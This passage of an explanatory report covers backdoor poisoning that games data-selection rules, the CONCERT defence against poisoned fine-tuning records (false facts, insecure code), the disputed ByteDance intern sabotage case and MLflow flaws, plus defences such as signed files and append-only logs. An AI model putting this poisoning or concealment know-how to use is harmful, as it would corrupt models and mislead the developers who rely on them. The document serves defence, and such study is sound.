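The ten rounds together selected 10% of the pool, and random selection picked about 10% of the poison, as expected. With 15 steps, the entropy rule picked 89.4% of the poison (Sp = 0.894), an enrichment of about 8.9. When the researchers forced the program to select all the poison in the first round, the backdoor worked on 46.0% of images, so better selection could have added little to the attack's success.

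With a different trigger, the entropy rule picked 81% of the poisoned images, but the backdoor worked only 25% of the time. The abstract's figure of up to 94% comes from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where the wave pattern also worked in 84% of cases under random selection. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably fall in any of these tests.

Nearly all the selected poison entered in the first round, because the attacker had optimised it against the model used in that round. The first round took 100 images from a pool of 10,000 that included 50 poisoned ones. About 45 of the 100 were poisoned, and all of these belonged to a single class out of ten. A developer who counted the labels in each batch would probably notice the imbalance, although Zhi and colleagues did not test this.

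The attack also depends on seeing the victim's model. When the attacker optimised the images on a different model, the program selected them about as often as random selection would. An attacker who can query the victim's model can instead train a generator of triggers that keep images looking ordinary but make the model uncertain about them. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) did this with up to about 520,000 queries. Even when the queries returned only a label, the backdoor worked on an average of 68% of CIFAR-10 images after 50 rounds of retraining.

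In one test, the attacker did better with 256 poisoned images in each of two rounds than with 512 in a single round. The researchers also submitted images to human labellers through Amazon's SageMaker service. The labellers gave 98.1% of the images with a trigger the label the attacker wanted, compared with 99.1% correct labels for clean images.

Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing the selection rule at random or combining several rules, so that the attacker cannot optimise for a single rule. They did not test either defence.

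### An audit of suppliers

Ren and colleagues propose CONCERT, a two-part defence that needs no examples of poison. The first part checks whether the selector picks one supplier's records more often than chance would explain.

In the earlier example, suppose ten suppliers each provided 1,000 of the 10,000 records and one of them provided all the poison. The developer keeps 1,500 records, so each supplier would have about 150 selected if its records were no better or worse than the rest, but the attacker has 600. The audit calculates the exact probability of a count at least that high if the 1,500 records had been drawn at random, which is practically zero. It then corrects for the number of suppliers, because with many suppliers, one is likely to have an unusual count by chance.

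Small suppliers are harder to judge. If 60 of a supplier's 200 records are selected, twice the expected number, the probability of this happening by chance is below one in a million. If 6 of 20 are selected, also twice the expected number, the probability is about 7%.

The test cannot distinguish a supplier that manipulated the selection from one whose records are simply good. An honest supplier with excellent records might have 250 of 1,000 selected, and the audit would almost certainly flag it. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing flagged suppliers instead of treating them as malicious.

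They report that the audit raised at least one alarm in 2.9% to 5.1% of simulations that kept the poisoned pool and its scores but assigned the records to suppliers at random. No supplier in these simulations was really better than another. A market in which honest suppliers differ in quality would produce more alarms, so this range is not the false-alarm rate for honest suppliers.

Attackers can also hide by using several accounts. If the 1,000 poisoned records in the example came from ten accounts that each also supplied 900 clean ones, every account would have exactly 150 records selected, and the audit would find nothing. In the experiments, spreading the poison over six suppliers cut the detection rate with the stricter correction to 28.5% for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code. With the more lenient correction, the rates fell to 48% and 34%.

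### Agreement between two selectors

In the second part of CONCERT, the developer adds another selector, the one whose ranking of the pool differs most from the first selector's. Each record gets the worse of its two ranks, and the developer keeps the same number of records as before. This part doesn't use information about suppliers.

Suppose a poisoned record is in the top 1% for the first selector but the top 60% for the second, while a clean record is in the top 10% and the top 20%. CONCERT uses the worse rank for each, 60% and 20%, so the clean record comes first. This works if poison written for one selector gets a mediocre rank from the other.

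| Measure | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| Enrichment with CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 |
| Reduction in harm | 75% | 100%; no insecure code in 90 cases in any of three runs |
| High-value clean records kept with CONCERT | 96% | 90% |
| High-value clean records kept by the second selector alone | 51% | 60% |

For false facts, an enrichment of 0.67 still leaves about 50 poisoned records among the 825 selected, down from about 270 before selection. The 75% reduction in harm comes from a single run. The second selector, AlpaGasus, took about 14 times as much computation as DEITA to score this pool, but the total was only about one hour on one graphics card.

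Taking the worse rank is important. Averaging the two ranks for insecure code let seven poisoned records through, because a very high rank from one selector could make up for a poor rank from the other.

The results depend on a second selector that rejects the poison. AlpaGasus rejects false facts, but IFD concentrates them about as much as DEITA does, so pairing DEITA with IFD would probably have worked badly. The rule of choosing the most dissimilar ranking picked AlpaGasus from three candidates. For insecure code, IFD was the only candidate, so that experiment did not test the rule. CONCERT was not tested on refusals, which both IFD and LESS concentrated.

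### Attackers that CONCERT leaves out

CONCERT does not rely on keeping the second selector secret. Ren and colleagues tested an attacker who knew both selectors and submitted the candidates with the best combined rank. CONCERT let no insecure code through, even with 32 candidates per instruction. In a weaker pool of false facts, enrichment under CONCERT rose only from 0.44 to 0.56.

This attacker could only choose among candidates written in the usual way. An attacker who repeatedly rewrote the records to satisfy both selectors might do better. There is some reason for concern, because the records that Li, Chen and colleagues optimised for DataMan also survived two other selectors much more often than ordinary poison did. All three selectors rate quality, so CONCERT might have chosen a less similar selector for the pair, but a developer who has only quality raters would not have that option.

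Ren and colleagues also exclude selectors that the attacker cannot copy, selectors designed for safety, and suppliers who learn over many deliveries which of their records the developer accepted. A data vendor paid per accepted record would get this feedback automatically. With enough deliveries, the vendor could learn which kinds of records the selector accepts without having a copy of it, just as a tuner learns which settings score well.

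## The ByteDance sabotage case and flaws in experiment-tracking software

Researchers staged almost all the attacks described so far, so they knew from the start what was wrong with the model. At ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, a research team reportedly spent months mistaking sabotage for technical faults. This is the best-documented report of tampering inside a company's training pipeline, although the two sides still dispute most of the technical details.

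### What ByteDance confirmed and what remains disputed

In October 2024 ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports that ByteDance called rumours of 8,000 affected graphics cards and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models.

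In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance said the interference took place in June and July 2024 and attributed it to the intern's dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. The notice, quoted in an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), gives no technical detail except that the intern wrote and altered code. The accounts of reversed training steps, random stalls and unsafe model files come from colleagues.

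ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November, according to *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (Xu, 2024). The court later ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, the news site ifeng (2026) reports. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

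The colleagues first made their allegations anonymously in October 2024, in a list that ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* translated. Two years later, five of them put their names to a longer statement, hours after the intern had given his own account on a podcast. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary on Huxiu, compares the two versions:

| | ByteDance's notice | Colleagues | The intern in 2026 |
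|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June to July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About ten days |
| Work affected | A research project | An image generator, then a video generator | One other intern's jobs |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Noise in stored weights, reversed steps, doubled gradients, unpredictable data order, random stalls, a hidden way in through shared storage | A program, written by GPT, that stopped or stalled the jobs about five times |

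The intern denied wrongdoing during the investigation, according to an unnamed insider cited in the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. He now admits breaking the rules but rejects the word "poisoning" and says he never touched anyone else's experiments. When the October 2026 articles appeared, he had not publicly answered his colleagues' technical claims.

Both sides therefore agree that he interfered with somebody's training jobs. They disagree about whether he also silently corrupted runs, which matters more for tuning. A program that only stops jobs could explain interrupted runs, but not runs that continued and produced wrong results. The colleagues have published code and vouch for it under their own names, but they are parties to the dispute. Press reports of the ruling describe no finding on the individual techniques.

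### Why sabotage can pass for a failed experiment

Training on many machines often fails without any sabotage. The Huxiu article that quotes the notice also cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 graphics cards, about one every three hours. At the same rate per card, a job on 100 machines with eight cards each would be interrupted roughly every two and a half days.

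The colleagues describe a job of about that size. At first the video project's runs failed every day or two, fairly close to the expected rate. Later they failed within two or three hours, more than 20 times the expected rate. New training software can also be unstable, so a high failure rate does not prove sabotage. But a team that had written down the expected rate would have had a reason to look beyond ordinary faults.

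The alleged changes also made failures hard to diagnose. According to the Huxiu commentary, the altered code doubled the gradients but logged normal values. It seeded the data shuffle with the current time instead of a fixed value, so the team could not reproduce a failure. In a typical episode, 99 machines worked and one failed but recovered after a restart.

Colleagues in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts and held handover meetings twice a day. They say the intern attended these meetings and adjusted his code based on what they planned to check. On 30 July, someone noticed altered code in the training software on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it, and the next day the team found suspicious files in the intern's personal folder. The intern said at the time that he had logged in to study the code.

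### How the reported changes would mislead tuning

In the image project, the reported sabotage led directly to wasted tuning. A longer Huxiu article (2026), based mainly on the colleagues' statement, describes a researcher who spent weeks adjusting the optimiser's momentum and the learning rate schedule because the generated images would not improve. The colleagues say somebody had added noise to the weights of a text encoder, the component that turns a caption into numbers, and then restored their overall scale, so simple statistics on the weights looked normal. Training recovered after the researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the encoder.

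If this account is right, the problem was outside the search space, so no learning rate could have fixed it. The comparisons made during those weeks also provided little evidence about which settings would work with clean weights.

Doubled gradients would cause a different error. Suppose the road-sign developer uses plain gradient descent and tries learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, of which 0.1 is best. With every gradient doubled, the three networks train as if at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the developer records 0.05 as the best rate. If that value stays in the configuration file after somebody removes the malicious code, later networks will train at half the best rate.

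Doubling every gradient would do almost no harm with Adam, because Adam's scaling cancels the factor of two, but it does not cancel reversed steps. If one small step in ten is reversed, it undoes about one of the other nine, so the model makes only about 80% of the normal progress. In a tuning run, an attacker could reverse steps in this way for one good candidate and leave the rest alone.

Random stalls can distort the choice of model even when nobody aims them at a particular candidate. If each machine has a 1% chance of a fault per hour, a ten-hour training run finishes undisturbed 90% of the time on one machine but only 37% of the time on ten. A developer who discards failed runs would therefore tend to choose smaller models, which need fewer machines.

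The colleagues also allege that the intern's own image generator, which they tested every day on an internal server, was really an open-source model called PixArt. According to the Huxiu commentary, only their account supports this, and no technical evidence is public. If this is true, the team judged the project's progress from another model's output.

### What experiment-tracking servers store

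Teams that train many candidate models usually record them on an experiment-tracking server. For each run, the training program sends the server its hyperparameters, its scores after each pass through the data, and files such as the trained weights. Developers then sort the runs by validation loss and load the saved weights from the best one. Anyone who can alter these records can influence which model is selected without interfering with training.

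MLflow is a widely used open-source program of this kind. Vulnerability databases published three flaws in it that bear on tuning:

| Flaw | What it allowed | Versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2651 | Overwriting other users' stored files | Up to 3.10.1.dev0 | 3.10.0 |
| Successor to CVE-2025-10279 | Altering model files in shared temporary folders | Before 3.11.0 | 3.11.0 |
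| CVE-2025-15381 | Reading records and adding assessments without permission | "Latest version" when reported | Not stated |

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the first flaw in *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026). When the server also handled file storage, one upload route did not check whether the user had rights to the particular file. The version numbers in the record overlap, since 3.10.1.dev0 is a development version that comes after 3.10.0. Administrators would be safer with 3.11.0 or later, which they need to fix the second flaw anyway.

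That second flaw let any account on the machine, or any member of the same user group, write to temporary folders. According to NVD, it is particularly serious where several machines share network storage, as on the data platform Databricks. MLflow's developers had only partly fixed the problem after a 2025 report.

Both flaws could leave the server showing a score that doesn't belong to the stored model. Suppose tuning selects network A, which has a validation loss of 0.25, and somebody then replaces its stored weights with those of a backdoored network. The server still shows 0.25, the loss measured on the original network.

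A replaced file can also harm the computer that loads it. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which can run code when loaded. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) demonstrates that such a file can secretly change the model and so affect its users. The ByteDance colleagues likewise allege that the intern used checkpoints, the saved states of a training run, to open a backdoor into the system.

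The third flaw affected assessments, which are ratings that people or programs attach to a model's recorded answers. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-15381*, any logged-in user could add them, even without rights to the experiment. A developer who picks prompts by these ratings could then be misled into choosing a bad prompt, much as false scores mislead an automatic tuner.

As described, none of the three flaws lets a user directly edit a stored validation loss or hyperparameter, though the first might allow it indirectly if a team keeps its configurations or evaluation results as files. The three records include no attack on a real developer, and the accounts of the ByteDance case concern training software and stored weights, so there is no confirmed example in either of someone changing scores or hyperparameters through a tracking server. The lack of an example is weak evidence that this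 has never happened, because vulnerability records describe software faults and a team may not notice one altered number.

### Access rights for each experiment

According to the Huxiu commentary, an intern had so much access because interns led major projects, and anyone running a large project had to log in to training machines and modify the software there. The colleagues also say that group members had write access to one another's folders so that they wouldn't have to duplicate terabytes of data, although read access would have been enough for that.

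Researchers could start every run from a read-only, approved copy of the software. They often need to modify training libraries, and a complete ban would slow them down, so anyone who wants to change a library could make a separate copy that only their own runs use. On the tracking server, teammates could read an experiment, but only its owner's jobs could write to it. A separate evaluation account could record the validation scores.

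The server and the cluster have to enforce these rights. In a Beijing case, a company moved a department to a new cluster and told its staff they could no longer use the old one. One engineer's old login still worked, and he used it to delete another department's models and training data. *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), on the news site ITHome, reports that the command ran for more than 17 hours before the company stopped it. The engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. Unlike the alleged changes at ByteDance, the deletion could not be mistaken for poor tuning.

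### Signed files and append-only logs

The developer signs a hash of each configuration file and checkpoint with a private key. The training program checks the signature before it opens the file, because loading a pickle file can run malicious code. This check would reveal the replaced weights in the MLflow example. Comparing a downloaded text encoder's hash with the publisher's would reveal added noise even if the weights kept their original scale.

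The same check should cover the installed training software. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report making similar allegations against the intern, alleges that he made the changes inside containers, the packaged environments in which the jobs ran. The team's version control did not track changes there. The later statement adds that he restored the files' original modification dates, which would defeat a check of dates but not of hashes. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it offers no protection if the signer is the attacker.

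An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. One common design links the entries by hashes:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody changes the logged loss for run 37 from 0.31 to 0.35, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the server could recompute all the hashes, so the developer should regularly copy the latest one to a system with different administrators. The log should cover scores, settings, file uploads and logins.

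Such a log would preserve any false value that the training program reported. The doubled gradients in the colleagues' account would still have appeared normal. Login records can narrow the search by showing who used a machine, as they reportedly did at ByteDance, but they cannot show what each person changed.

### Independent re-runs

Re-running an experiment can expose false values because it produces new ones to compare them with. As with false scores fed to a tuner, the developer should repeat some failed candidates as well as the winner. The re-runs need signed software and data, and machines that the original team cannot modify. In the nine-candidate road-sign grid, repeating the winner and two surprising failures would increase the search's computation by a third.

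The two scores will rarely match exactly. If the validation loss normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014. A difference of 0.02 could easily be chance, while one of 0.05 would justify an investigation. At first, the developer should tell only a few people about the investigation, because the ByteDance intern allegedly followed his colleagues' search for the fault.

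The re-run also needs its own copies of any pretrained weights. In the image project, changing the optimiser settings could not help as long as each new run loaded the same damaged text encoder from shared storage.
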